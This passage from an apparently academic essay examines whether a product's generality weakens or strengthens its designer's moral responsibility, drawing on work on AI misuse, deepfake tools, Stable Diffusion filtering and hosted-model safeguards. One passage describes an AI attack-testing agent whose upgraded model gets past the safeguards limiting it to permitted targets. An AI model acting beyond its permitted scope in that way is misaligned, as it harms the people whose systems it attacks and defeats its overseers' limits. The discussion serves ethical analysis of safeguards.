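The comparison with platforms has a similar gap. The paper cites legal protections, which lawmakers may have granted for reasons other than the breadth of the service. Railroads and telephone companies, for instance, have traditionally had to serve everyone, and it would be harsh to then hold them responsible for what their customers do. That reason doesn't carry over to a chatbot company, which can close a customer's account.

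This suggests an answer to Grimmelmann and Widder's question about why generative AI's other uses should override its harmful ones. Good uses override bad ones only to the extent that stopping the bad uses would mean losing the good ones. If a precaution would prevent a hundred frauds a year but make the product slightly slower, the frauds should be weighed against the lost speed. They should be weighed against the product's total value only when the choice is between selling it as it is and not selling it at all.

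The claim about inseparability also needs care. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* denies that any single comprehensive method could block harmful uses in every context, but it accepts that people can constrain particular aspects of a general system in particular ways. A maker's inability to prevent all misuse does not determine whether it should prevent the misuse it can.

Generality supports this argument more than it supports the others, because a product with many uses tends to have many good ones, and its malleability makes the bad uses hard to remove. The argument also applies to some narrow products. Morphine has one main purpose, relieving pain, and the property that makes it good at this also makes it easy to abuse. The argument would not apply to a general product whose good uses were trivial. It depends on the size of the benefit and how much of it a precaution would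 remove, and the number of purposes is only a rough guide to either.

### Tracing a harm back through the software

Wolf and colleagues count generality as one of five considerations and give a procedure for applying it. They begin with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's 2016 paper on "faultless responsibility", which deals with harms that arise when many people each do something harmless in itself. Floridi worried that when responsibility is spread over many people, it too easily happens that nobody is held responsible. On his account, anyone who was a source of the harm is answerable for it, whatever they intended, and the aim is to protect the people it affects.

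His procedure uses a diagram that resembles a simple neural network. The inputs on the left are decisions that people have already made. The agents in the middle act on those inputs, and the combined result is on the right. To assign responsibility, one works back from each outcome to the agents who contributed to it, repeating the step as needed. The process stops before the inputs, so the people who made those earlier decisions get no share of the responsibility.

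One objection to Floridi's approach is that it identifies the people involved without showing how much responsibility each should bear. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* raises this objection to a later statement of the idea by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi, using the chatbot Tay as its example. One analysis of that case assigned responsibility mainly to Tay's designers, its developers and the people who decided to release it, rather than to the Twitter users who trained it. The paper doubts that the users were so much less responsible, and identifying both groups as involved would not settle how to divide responsibility between them.

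Wolf and colleagues have a different concern about Floridi's diagram, which they call the Fixed History model. It treats existing software as just an input, so the software's developers are never responsible for what people do with it. They therefore add a second diagram, the Chained History model, which joins two networks. The first network produces a piece of software, and other people in the second network use it to produce a further result. Responsibility for that result can then pass back through the software to the people who made it. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook's interface for outside programmers, for example, the first network was the people who built the interface and the second was the people who used it to influence voters. Under the Fixed History model, only the second group could be responsible.

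The five features that help an analyst choose between the two models are closeness to the hardware, risk, data, control over or knowledge of future users, and generality. Wolf and colleagues illustrate the first with painting supplies. Brushes and pigments do not steer anyone toward a particular subject, so their maker deserves neither praise for a sign that reads "Welcome Home" nor blame for a racist threat. Wolf and colleagues would judge the maker differently if its spray paint proved especially useful for large-scale graffiti and it did nothing to discourage this. On risk, they observe that someone who handles material for nuclear weapons is far more responsible for later uses than someone who handles lumber. On data, they contrast a calculator app, which receives only the numbers people type in, with software that has access to private information.

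In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf later applied the features to AI. They found that closeness to the hardware is irrelevant, that generality favors the Fixed History model, and that the other three features favor the Chained model. Applying the features to a present-day chatbot gives much the same result.

| Feature | Rule in Wolf and colleagues | Result for a present-day chatbot |
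|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | The closer, the stronger the case for Fixed History | Far from the hardware, so no help to Fixed History |
| Risk | Riskier software: Chained History | Chained History |
| Sensitivity of data | More sensitive data: Chained History | Chained History |
| Control over later use | More control: Fixed History | Mostly unknown users, so Chained History |
| Generality | General purpose: Fixed History; special purpose: Chained History | Fixed History |

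The entry on data is hard to dispute, since users paste medical letters, contracts and family quarrels into chatbots. The entry on risk is right, but the main reason Wolf and colleagues gave for it fits chatbots poorly. They considered AI risky above all when it goes on learning after release, as Tay did, whereas a chatbot may keep the same trained parameters until its maker issues a new version. Their second reason fits better, because most requests to chatbots are more like assigning new students to dormitory rooms than adding two numbers. Room assignment, unlike addition, has no guaranteed correct answer, and software for such problems has to put some people's interests ahead of others'.

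Three of the table's four features favor the Chained model, but this doesn't settle the choice, because the features have no fixed ranking. A chatbot company could accept every entry and still insist that generality should outweigh the other three. Choosing the Chained model makes the developers candidates for responsibility, but doesn't by itself mean they are to blame.

Grodzinsky and colleagues add a position between blame and innocence, which they take from Goetze, another writer on AI. If a stranger uses an open machine-learning project to do harm, someone who contributed to it might feel ashamed and think she owes an account of herself, as a parent might after a child's crime, without being directly to blame. Grodzinsky and colleagues would not extend this to a person who writes software for hijacking heart pacemakers. They also insist that developers try to anticipate problems before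 releasing a system, and that those who don't are answerable in the ordinary way.

Control is the feature that causes the most trouble. Wolf and colleagues hold that, in some cases, the more a developer controls or knows about the future users, the less responsible she is for what they do. We usually think the reverse, that people are responsible for what they could have prevented. Their example is a professor who writes a program to show a class of cybersecurity professionals how a recent attack worked. If he takes care to keep the program inside the class, he bears less responsibility for later attacks than if he posts it on an open website. That seems right, but the reason is that he *used* his control. A colleague who had the same control but didn't bother to restrict the program would be more to blame.

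Knowing who the users are can likewise count for or against a designer. In another of their cases, a company sells a device for seeing through walls, but only to the police and the military. It then plans to sell to anyone a jamming device that makes people appear several meters from where they are. Knowing who the buyers are counts in the company's favor for the first product, but it would count heavily against a company that knew its buyers were all burglars.

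Wolf and colleagues also rely on the usual view without remarking on it. They suggest that we don't blame people who write low-level system software partly because they seem to have so little control over later users. Lack of control thus lowers responsibility in their discussion of hardware and raises it in their discussion of users. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold only the second position, saying that open-source developers are more responsible because they have less control. The two positions can be reconciled if the second is about precaution. A developer who knows she will have no say after release has more reason to think hard beforehand. If she has done so, her lack of control afterward is a reason to blame her less.

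Wolf and colleagues argue that generality itself weakens the designer's responsibility. Their example is a touch-screen driver, the software that lets a device register a finger on the glass. Every app on the device uses the driver, so we learn almost nothing about whether an app is dangerous from the fact that it uses it. Face-recognition software also has several uses, but all of them carry some risk to privacy. Their argument is a version of the argument from ignorance, and a good one, because the driver makes the same small contribution to every app, good or bad.

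A chatbot is general in another way, because it contributes something different to each task and may do most of the work. The developers of a touch-screen driver have no reason to investigate a fraud just because the fraudster's phone uses their driver, but if a chatbot wrote his letters, the letters show what it was helping him do.

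## Why might generality strengthen the designer's responsibility?

A designer who can't list all the misuses of a product may still know that there will be some. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that can help with almost anything people do in writing. Some people use writing to cheat widows, threaten neighbors and forge references, so the company can predict that some customers will use the chatbot to commit such crimes. It can be more confident in that prediction if the chatbot can do more.

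This argument from foreseeability by type starts from the same fact as the designer's plea of ignorance, that the specific uses of a general-purpose artifact are hard to foresee. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion, that the maker of a narrow product, such as a medical diagnostic tool, has a clearer responsibility because it can foresee more. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about legal liability in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that even when a developer can predict the field in which people will use a general-purpose model, it probably can't predict the specific outcome. They add that the law doesn't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organize by phone.

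Both sides can be right, because breadth makes it more certain that some harm will occur but harder to predict which. A type of harm can be described broadly ("somebody will do something bad with this") or specifically ("fraudsters will use this to write letters that appear to come from a bank"). Only the specific description helps a designer decide what to test or which requests to refuse. Knowing that an artifact has many uses supports only the broad description, and designers usually learn the specific ones from experience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors have already used AI-generated content to deceive and defraud people, so chatbot companies can no longer call fraud unforeseeable.

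A designer who knows only that a product will have harmful uses still ought to look for them, by testing before release and watching for misuse afterward. Similarly, a landlord who knows only that an old forty-room building must have something wrong with it is at fault if he never has it inspected, though not for failing to mend a particular pipe he has never heard of. Once the designer finds a harmful use, it has a reason to guard against that use in particular. Wang and colleagues also reject the idea that the difficulty of foresight exempts the companies that build the underlying models, partly because those companies can still control what they release.

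### Civilian AI in war

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, apply this reasoning to companies that develop AI for civilian purposes and then find others using it in conflicts, including disinformation campaigns between countries formally at peace. They suggest calling AI "omni-use" because people can apply many systems across a very broad range of fields, perhaps after a little tuning. Flight technology also passed from civilian life into war, but its role in a missile was limited to making it fly. AI can help people design the missile, combine data from several sensors and coordinate the strike.

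Trusilo and Danks argue that people are responsible for what they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they intended it. They imagine an evil machine that kills a random person if a certain man takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If he doesn't know the machine exists, his breathing may cause a death, but he isn't to blame. A man who throws a rock at someone's head, by contrast, can't excuse himself by saying that he refused to think about what would happen. Since experts widely recognize that AI is omni-use, developers can foresee that people will use their systems in conflicts. Trusilo and Danks infer that developers have a prima facie responsibility for such uses, which they can reduce or remove by taking precautions.

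In one of their cases, the software company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on a tuned version of an open-source language model from EleutherAI. They found no evidence that anyone had designed that model for war. In another, Ukraine used Clearview's face-recognition software to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. Use in a conflict is not always misuse, since telling a family that their son has died is hardly wrong. So even if a designer can foresee a military use, somebody still has to judge whether that use is wrong.

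A third case concerns a fairly narrow system. Researchers at a drug discovery company used their own generative model to design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, to show what was possible. The misuse was foreseeable because it was so close to the intended use. A model that predicts how molecules affect the body helps a poisoner for much the same reason it helps a chemist. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* claims that narrowness can make a harm easier to foresee.

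Trusilo and Danks consider the objection that nobody holds a hammer manufacturer responsible for what people do with hammers. Their principle seems to cover the manufacturer too, because anyone who sells a million hammers can foresee that somebody will use one to hit another person. They stress that AI improves many other technologies. This shows that AI can do more damage, but it doesn't make hammer attacks harder to foresee. Their own point about precautions suggests a better answer. A hammer manufacturer can do almost nothing to prevent assaults without making the hammer worse, so it has met its duty once it has given the matter some thought. An AI developer has more options. The two cases differ in which reasonable precautions are available, and a product's breadth doesn't determine that.

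They propose three precautions:

- *Testing.* Before release, the developer compares how well ordinary people and experts perform a dangerous task with the system, for example by having college students and experienced commanders plan a military operation.
- *Watermarks.* The developer hides identifying marks in the model's parameters and in its outputs, so that investigators can trace a misused model or a piece of propaganda back to its source.
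- *Monitoring and reporting.* The developer watches for conflict-related use, and companies share what they find through a government-led clearinghouse.

These are ways of finding out about misuse, and they can stop it only through changes the developer makes as a result. They fit the landlord's duty to inspect. A developer can discharge its responsibility in advance, which also suggests that Trusilo and Danks have mainly established a duty of precaution.

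### The options a designer opens to others

Illies and Meijers (2014), in *Artefacts, Agency, and Action Schemes*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a designer changes in other people's lives. They define a person's "action scheme" as the range of actions open to her in a situation, each with its own degree of attractiveness. A driver can still speed over a speed bump, but the risk of wrecking her car makes speeding less attractive. Energy-saving light bulbs had the opposite effect from the one their promoters wanted, because they made it cheap to leave the lights on and many people left them on for longer.

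Illies and Meijers distinguish responsibility for an action and its effects from "second-order responsibility", which is responsibility for changing someone's action scheme. A doctor who performs an ultrasound scan has the first kind of responsibility for the scan and the news it brings. She and the engineers who developed the machine also have second-order responsibility, because parents now face decisions they might not otherwise have had to consider, such as whether to have an abortion. The parents remain fully responsible for what they decide. Illies and Meijers can therefore accept that nobody is to blame for another person's free choice and still hold designers responsible for the choices they give people.

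They think designers usually take too narrow a view. A designer who supplies instructions and makes sure the product works safely when people follow them has considered one plan of use, but the product may have made a hundred other actions easier. A more general artifact makes more of these other actions easier, which seems to support the view that generality strengthens the designer's responsibility.

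But on this account, the designer's responsibility depends more on the uses a person knows about than on the number of possible uses. An option she doesn't know about is not part of her action scheme, and few smartphone owners know everything their phones can do. A chatbot can suggest a burglary method that a laptop's user would have had to think of herself, so the chatbot's designer may bear more responsibility than the laptop's, even if the two products have the same range of possible uses.

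The account also doesn't determine whether a general artifact changes people's options for the worse. Illies and Meijers say that one action scheme is better than another if the only difference is an extra option that is morally preferable to the rest. A chatbot adds thousands of options, some good and some bad, and this rule doesn't cover such a mixture. Illies and Meijers deliberately leave further criteria to ethical theory. So the designer of a very general artifact has a lot of responsibility, but may be able to fully justify having made it.

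In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2011) object that only actions can have moral properties, so a set of options cannot be morally better or worse. Illies and Meijers reply with the case of someone in a runaway trolley who must kill people whichever way she turns. It seems natural to call her situation morally worse than one with a third track on which nobody dies. Even if Peterson and Spahn are right, their objection does little to reduce designers' responsibility, because releasing a product is an action, and we can judge it by the options it opens.

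### Responsibility that does not shrink when people share it

In a short statement known as "The Rules", a group of computing professionals and scholars rejected the argument that a company with a billion users has only a tiny responsibility because so many people share it. Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, traces the statement to a workshop of philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers in March 2010. More than 50 people from nine countries had signed it by the time of a later paper with the same main title (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012), which gives the text of all five rules.

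Rule 1 makes the people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. Rule 3 makes people who knowingly use it responsible for that use. Rule 2 states, in terms close to John Ladd's, that this shared responsibility "is not a zero-sum game", so nobody's responsibility falls simply because more people become involved. Each person must answer for the artifact's effects "to the degree to which these effects are reasonably foreseeable by that person".

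The rule is stated without proof, but ordinary cases support it. If three nurses each skip the same check on a patient, each is as careless as a nurse who skips it alone. The rule defeats the company's excuse, since adding users doesn't reduce what the company should have done. But it doesn't show that adding uses increases the company's responsibility. Any increase has to come from the clause on foreseeability, which again raises the question of how specifically to describe a type of harm. The word "simply" also allows responsibility to fall for other reasons, such as a lack of control.

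The signatories probably had software more specialized than a chatbot in mind. Grodzinsky and colleagues say that developers need to trust users not to do bizarre and unanticipated things with an artifact, and that a user with an unintended purpose should first ask its creator for advice. This is sensible for a hospital that wants to adapt an accounting program to track its medicines, but it makes little sense for a chatbot, because its makers intended no particular purpose and could not answer a billion requests for advice.

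Floridi's account of faultless responsibility goes further than Rule 2 by holding everyone who contributed to a harm fully responsible for it by default. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this account to people who build AI that tests computer defenses by attacking them. It then examines whether toolmakers can foresee and prevent the consequences, as blame ordinarily requires. Blaming careful toolmakers for harm they could not foresee would treat them as if they had known about it in advance.

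### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The expected number of harms in a year is the number of users multiplied by the summed yearly chances that a user will commit each harmful use:

expected harms = users × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)

Suppose a narrow tool has 10,000 users and one harmful use, and each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of committing it in a given year. That is one harm every ten years on average. Suppose a general tool has a billion users and 50 harmful uses, and each user has a 1 in 10 million chance of committing each one in a given year. Each user of the general tool is half as likely to cause harm, with a total chance of 5 in a million a year compared with 10 in a million for the narrow tool. But because it has a billion users, the general tool leads to about 5,000 harms a year.

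The narrow tool's maker has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing any harm this year, while the general tool's maker is practically certain to see some. If the general tool's users act independently, its maker can predict with 95 percent confidence that the number of cases will be within about 140 of 5,000, without knowing who the victims will be.

The increase in harm here comes from the general tool's wider adoption, not its breadth, so the example is not a strong case for the strengthening view. With the same number of users, the general tool would lead to half as many harms a year as the narrow one: 0.05 rather than 0.1 with 10,000 users, and 5,000 rather than 10,000 with a billion.

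The last column of the table supposes that a safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve the harm from either tool.

| Tool | Users | Harmful uses | Yearly chance of each, per user | Expected harms a year | Cost per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | $20 million |
| General | 1 billion | 50 | 1 in 10 million | 5,000 | $400 |
| General, few users | 10,000 | 50 | 1 in 10 million | 0.05 | $40 million |
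| Narrow, many users | 1 billion | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | $200 |

Breadth may still matter indirectly, because people adopt a product partly for the many things it does. A narrow tool such as a lock-pick is unlikely to attract a billion buyers. The example also assumes that each harmful use of the general tool is much rarer than the narrow tool's one harmful use. If all 50 were as common as that one, each user of the general tool would be 50 times as dangerous as a user of the narrow tool, and breadth would increase the harm directly. We would have to measure a real product's misuse to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

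The cost column shows why the maker of a popular general tool can have a much heavier duty of precaution. That maker can avert 2,500 harms for $1 million, or $400 each, while the narrow tool's maker would pay $20 million to avert one. If the harm is the loss of someone's savings, a maker clearly should spend $400 to prevent it but probably need not spend $20 million.

The $400 figure holds only if one safeguard works against all 50 harmful uses. If each use needs its own $1 million safeguard, the total cost is $50 million, or $20,000 per harm averted. That may still be worth paying to prevent the loss of a pension, but it is not worth paying to prevent a rude letter. In this case breadth weakens the duty, because the maker of a narrow tool with a billion users would need only one safeguard and would pay $200 per harm averted.

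These sums don't determine who is to blame. Suppose the general tool's maker buys every safeguard worth buying and 2,500 harms still happen each year. It foresaw what kinds of harm would occur and roughly how many, but it isn't at fault, because it did what it should have done. But the narrow tool's maker may be to blame for its one harm in ten years if it could have prevented that harm for $50 and didn't.

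If the general tool's maker buys no safeguard, it is at fault for neglecting its duty. But the safeguard would have spared only half of the tool's 5,000 victims, and perhaps nobody can tell which half. A woman who lost her savings can show that the maker was careless and that the safeguard would have given her an even chance of escaping, but not that the carelessness caused her loss.

### The benefits grow too

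A billion users presumably also do far more good with a tool than 10,000 users do. If benefits and harms both grow in proportion to adoption, the balance between them is no worse for a popular product than for an obscure one. This is a reasonable defense of selling the tool, but not of omitting a safeguard that would prevent harm without reducing the benefits.

The two questions are easy to confuse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of crimes involving AI agents, mentions a disputed definition on which people are negligent if the probability of a loss multiplied by its size exceeds the expected utility of what they are doing. If a chatbot's whole value counts as the utility, its maker could be very careless without being negligent. The better-known version, from the American judge Learned Hand, weighs the expected loss against the burden of taking precautions. In the worked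 example that burden is $1 million, however much the tool is worth.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* criticizes the definition as too close to utilitarianism, and warns against presuming that developers can accurately predict good outcomes when their lawyers will argue that they can't predict harm. The point about prediction is fair for types of use, because a company that can predict that students will use its chatbot for homework can also predict that some will use it to cheat.

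Benefits matter more if a safeguard is a nuisance to honest users. Suppose it refuses some innocent requests, which costs each user the equivalent of $1 a year. This adds $1 billion for the general tool, raising the cost of averting a harm from $400 to about $400,000. Wide adoption makes a safeguard cheap per harm averted only if its cost is fixed, because a cost that falls on every user grows as fast as the harm does.

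Trusilo and Danks underrate this kind of drawback when they discuss monitoring. They dismiss privacy objections, arguing that almost all companies already make money from user data. But a woman who puts up with advertisements based on her conversations may still mind if a stranger reads her questions about a miscarriage, and her objection is not an attempt to avoid responsibility.

The total benefit also doesn't show who receives it. The user who gets a better cover letter and the widow who loses her savings are usually different people, and the widow may never have used a chatbot. One can think the benefits justify selling the product and still think the widow has a strong claim to a cheap precaution.

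### The harm might have happened anyway

Some of the 5,000 harms in the example would have happened without the tool. If 80 percent of the wrongdoers would have done the same harm by other means, the tool adds 1,000 harms, and the safeguard prevents 500 of them at $2,000 each. If the share is 99 percent, the safeguard prevents only 25, at $40,000 each, or $2 million each if every harmful use needs its own safeguard.

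So this objection can defeat the case for a particular safeguard only if there is evidence that the share is high. A maker's assertion that criminals would have found another way is not evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some risks have clear evidence of harm and effective ways to address them, while for others both the effects of AI and the value of countermeasures remain uncertain.

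Trusilo and Danks intend their tests to measure what an AI system adds to people's abilities, but comparing novices with experts is not enough. If students using a chatbot plan an operation nearly as well as officers do, they may have learned a great deal from the chatbot, or the task may have been easy. Testing a group of students without the chatbot would help to distinguish these explanations. The test would still show only what the system enables people to do, so the maker would also have to estimate how many of them want to do it.

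The objection is often that a customer would have gone to a competitor. Suppose five companies sell similar chatbots, and a fraudster refused by one can use any of the other four. Each company can truthfully say that its own refusal would prevent nothing, even though the five could stop him if they all refused. This gives them good reason to act together, but does little to justify all of them continuing to help him.

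### Nobody can foresee everything

If designers had to guard against every possible misuse of a product that can do almost anything, they could never release it, because they could always think of another misuse. The view that generality strengthens the designer's responsibility would be absurd if it required this.

A sale can't be wrong just because the seller foresees that somebody will be harmed. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars, and knife makers know that some of their knives will be used in stabbings. Barbara Fried makes a related point in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, which discusses moral theories that try to avoid adding up benefits and harms across people. Almost everything we do puts someone at a small risk of serious harm. Even frying an egg could start a fire that burns down the apartment next door. A principle that forbade all such risks would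 forbid nearly all action, so Fried argues that these theories end up accepting that small benefits to many people can justify a risk of serious harm to one, which is the conclusion they set out to reject.

Once we accept such trade-offs, the duty has a limit. Suppose averting one harm of a certain kind is worth $100,000, and a safeguard that halves one misuse costs $1 million a year. The safeguard is worth buying only if that misuse would otherwise cause at least 20 harms a year. That is one harm for every 50 million users if the product has a billion users, and one for every 500 if it has 10,000. The maker of the popular product must therefore worry about much rarer misuses, but it can still ignore the rarest.

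The duty to look for misuses has a limit for the same reason. A team's first week of testing will probably uncover more than its fiftieth, and at some point the harm that another week is likely to prevent no longer justifies the effort. If a maker stops there and a customer later invents a fraud that nobody had imagined, the maker isn't to blame for it, even though it knew that something of the sort might happen.

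The demandingness objection is strongest when a product becomes popular unexpectedly. Suppose a student writes a voice-cloning program and posts it online, and 200 people download it. She has little reason to spend a month studying fraud. If 100 million people are using it two years later, the example implies that somebody ought to be taking serious precautions, even though she hasn't changed the code. She may not be able to afford them, and if everyone already has a copy, she may have no way to add a safeguard.

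## Does it matter whether the designer can restrict harmful uses?

The student who posted the voice-cloning program can't stop people from misusing it because she has no control, meaning the power to restrict how people use a product once they have it. The program itself isn't general, since it only imitates voices. Developers often confuse generality with a lack of control. A developer who says "it's just a tool" may mean that the tool has too many uses for anyone to foresee, or that nobody can recall it once strangers have copies.

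People naturally confuse the two features because the most familiar general-purpose artifacts have both. A hammer's maker has no control over it after the sale, and for a long time computer makers were in much the same position. Malleability also links the two features, since a user who can reshape a product can often remove the maker's restrictions.

How general an AI product is does not determine how much control its maker has over its use. A hosted model may help with almost anything people do in writing, but because it runs on the company's own servers, the company can change it overnight, refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model can be just as general, but anyone can download and alter its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and its maker can't recall it. Narrow products vary in the same way. A face-swapping program has one function whether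 its maker runs it on a server and checks each picture or publishes the code and never sees a picture.

A designer who claims they couldn't have stopped a misuse is offering a different excuse from one who claims they couldn't have foreseen it. We can't tell whether the first claim is true by looking at the product's range of uses.

### Developers who said they had no control

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 members of a project that makes free software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. Some wrote the code, while others moderated the project's forums or used the software. The leaders publicly opposed fake news and pornography made without consent, and their forum rules banned even discussion of sexual material.

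The leaders of the deepfake project had released its code under a license that lets anyone run, copy and change it, as long as any version they pass on carries the same terms. Such licenses protect the right to run a program for any purpose, which the free software movement calls Freedom 0. The leaders concluded that they could not restrict anyone. They had considered adding a pornography filter or a watermark marking the videos as fake, but expected somebody to remove it. One leader also feared that users would then move to the altered copy, where nobody enforced any ethical rules. Another participant observed that some deepfake apps do filter out nude pictures, which they can do because users have to send their photographs to the maker's server.

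Several participants said the project was only a tool. One compared its developers to people who make paint and canvas, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture. Wolf and colleagues also excuse the makers of brushes and pigments, but on the grounds that paint is a general product that doesn't steer anyone toward a particular subject. That reason doesn't apply to face-swapping software, which has one function, and that function is most of what a person needs to put a classmate into a pornographic video. The remaining defense is that the user made the choice, which the maker of a lock-pick could also claim.

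Many participants also thought deepfakes were inevitable because the original algorithm was already in circulation, so stopping work would at most delay them. One leader, discussing the likelihood that someone had used the software to try to influence an election, said that person would otherwise have found a competing program. But by the same reasoning, the project would make little difference to artists and satirists, who could also use alternatives. Yet a developer said he was driven to make an "impenetrable area of computer science" as accessible as possible.

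The one restraint the leaders kept was to refuse technical support. They banned people who asked for help with pornographic deepfakes, which one leader called the best they could do. The license required them to let anyone run the code, but it did not require them to provide support. However, one leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from the software's crash reports. He tried not to look at those details and used the reports to fix the program, which helped users he would have refused to help in the forum.

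Widder and colleagues distinguish harms of implementation, which come from faults in the code or data, from harms of use, which would remain even if the software worked perfectly. Open source is good for exposing the first kind because anyone can inspect the code. By contrast, a participant recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed deepfake app. But inspecting the code won't reveal harms of use, and open source also makes it easier for people to copy the program and use it for whatever they like.

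Widder and colleagues interviewed 11 volunteers from one project, so the interviews don't show what open-source developers in general think. They chose the project as an extreme case and because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics. All 11 participants were men, although nearly all pornographic deepfakes depict women. The interviews record how participants explained their choices, but nobody measured whether refusing support prevented any misuse.

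### Would restrictions have been pointless?

One participant disagreed with the leaders about filters. He said that people who want abusive pornography mostly want the end result, and that a restriction in the code would stop many of them, though not the very good programmers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that he was right. It compares three generations of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator made by Stability AI, by searching a popular site where users share images and altered versions of such models.

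| Version | Adult images in the training data | Search hits for adult images | Adult variants of the model | Adult variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Largely left in | Over 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x (late 2022) | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| XL (2023) | Apparently left in | Over 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The drop isn't all due to people giving up on adult content, because ordinary variants fell sharply too. The ratios in the last column imply that users had made about 76,000 other variants of the first version and only about 930 of the second. Adult variants fell by a factor of about 200 and ordinary ones by about 80, so most people had stopped using the model. Some of them said this was because of the filtering. The safeguard may therefore have worked partly by making the product unpopular, and Stability AI seems to have abandoned the filtering in the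 next version. Kamachee and colleagues use the adult counts as a stand-in for abuse because nobody can count the abuse directly, but those counts also include lawful images of consenting or invented people.

Still, before release, Stability AI had a choice that affected how people later used its model. It could also learn from DALL-E 2, a hosted image generator that OpenAI had released four months before Stable Diffusion. OpenAI reported filtering the training data, users' requests and the generated images. It required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. People still got some adult images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI released its model with terms of use that it couldn't enforce and a filter that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off.

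Hosting a model lets a company restrict harmful uses, but the company still has to do so. In late December 2025, users of Grok, a model hosted by Elon Musk's company xAI, used its image-editing feature on photographs of real people. At the peak, Grok produced 7,751 sexualized images in an hour. xAI can hardly claim that it lacked control. It is in the same position as the professor's colleague who could have kept an attack program inside the classroom but made no effort to.

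Kamachee and colleagues found a similar pattern among open-weight video generators. They searched several sites for the ten most popular model families. On Reddit, the Wan models from the Chinese company Alibaba accounted for 40 percent of the hits in adult forums and 16 percent in others. The evidence for a link with adult content is weaker on the model-sharing site, where Wan accounted for 94 percent of adult videos but also 91 percent of the rest. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering adult material. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten developers for details and received one brief reply.

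The developers in Widder's study would answer that other models are already available, so one company's restraint achieves nothing. Kamachee and colleagues reply that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and obstacles that an expert could overcome may stop them. They compare this to piracy. According to one analysis, removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though films were still fairly easy to pirate. The comparison is reasonable, but that figure measures the effect of changing search results, and nobody has measured the equivalent for deepfakes.

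Sites that distribute models have some control too. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) analyzed over 2,000 models that users had altered to depict particular people, and found that 96 percent targeted women. The sites prohibited sexual images made without consent but enforced the rule poorly. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, one of the largest sites banned models of real people. Users soon uploaded archived copies of more than 5,000 of these models to another site, Hugging Face, which left some up for nearly five months although they broke its rules. The ban made abusive models harder to find for a while, and the effect could have lasted longer if Hugging Face had enforced its rules.

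### Tools built on someone else's model

A developer may control the tool but not the AI model inside it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* gives the example of a developer who builds an AI program that tests computer defenses by attacking them. The program has the best available safeguards, so it attacks only the systems it has permission to test. A year later, a user replaces the model with a newer one, or the model's provider upgrades it, and the new model gets past the safeguards even though the developer's code hasn't changed.

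The paper finds little basis for blaming a diligent developer who could neither foresee nor prevent this. That seems right for the first such case, but less so as more cases occur. Models improve every few months, and the paper reports that one testing program became 16 to 25 times more successful with the models released around November 2025. A developer who now assumes that the model will stay the same is making a foreseeable mistake, even if she can't predict exactly how it will change. She can at least publish which actions her program will refuse and which it can't refuse, as the paper recommends.

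Some safeguards that developers add guard against malfunction but do almost nothing to prevent misuse. For example, requiring a person to approve each step helps an honest tester avoid accidents, but a criminal will approve the attack.

### How companies restrict hosted models

The company that runs a model has more options. It publishes a usage policy that lists forbidden purposes. It trains the model to refuse some requests, and it may run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. It can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and close accounts that break the policy. None of these measures prevents all misuse, and the major companies regularly publish reports on the misuse of their models.

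The hardest part of restricting harmful uses is deciding what to refuse. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best way of answering all of them. Claude should refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million means harm. It may answer some others even if most senders mean harm, because the harm they could do is small. This is a policy toward all users at once, which the Talmud's ruling on strangers did not cover.

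In the first draft of its Model Spec (2024), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told the model to assume good intentions when someone asked for fairly harmless information. If the user turned out to be lying about his purpose, OpenAI regarded this as misuse by a human rather than misbehavior by the AI, and could act against his account under its usage policy. OpenAI has since revised the document several times. Dividing responsibility this way is sensible, but it moves only part of the responsibility to the user, because OpenAI still has to enforce the policy.

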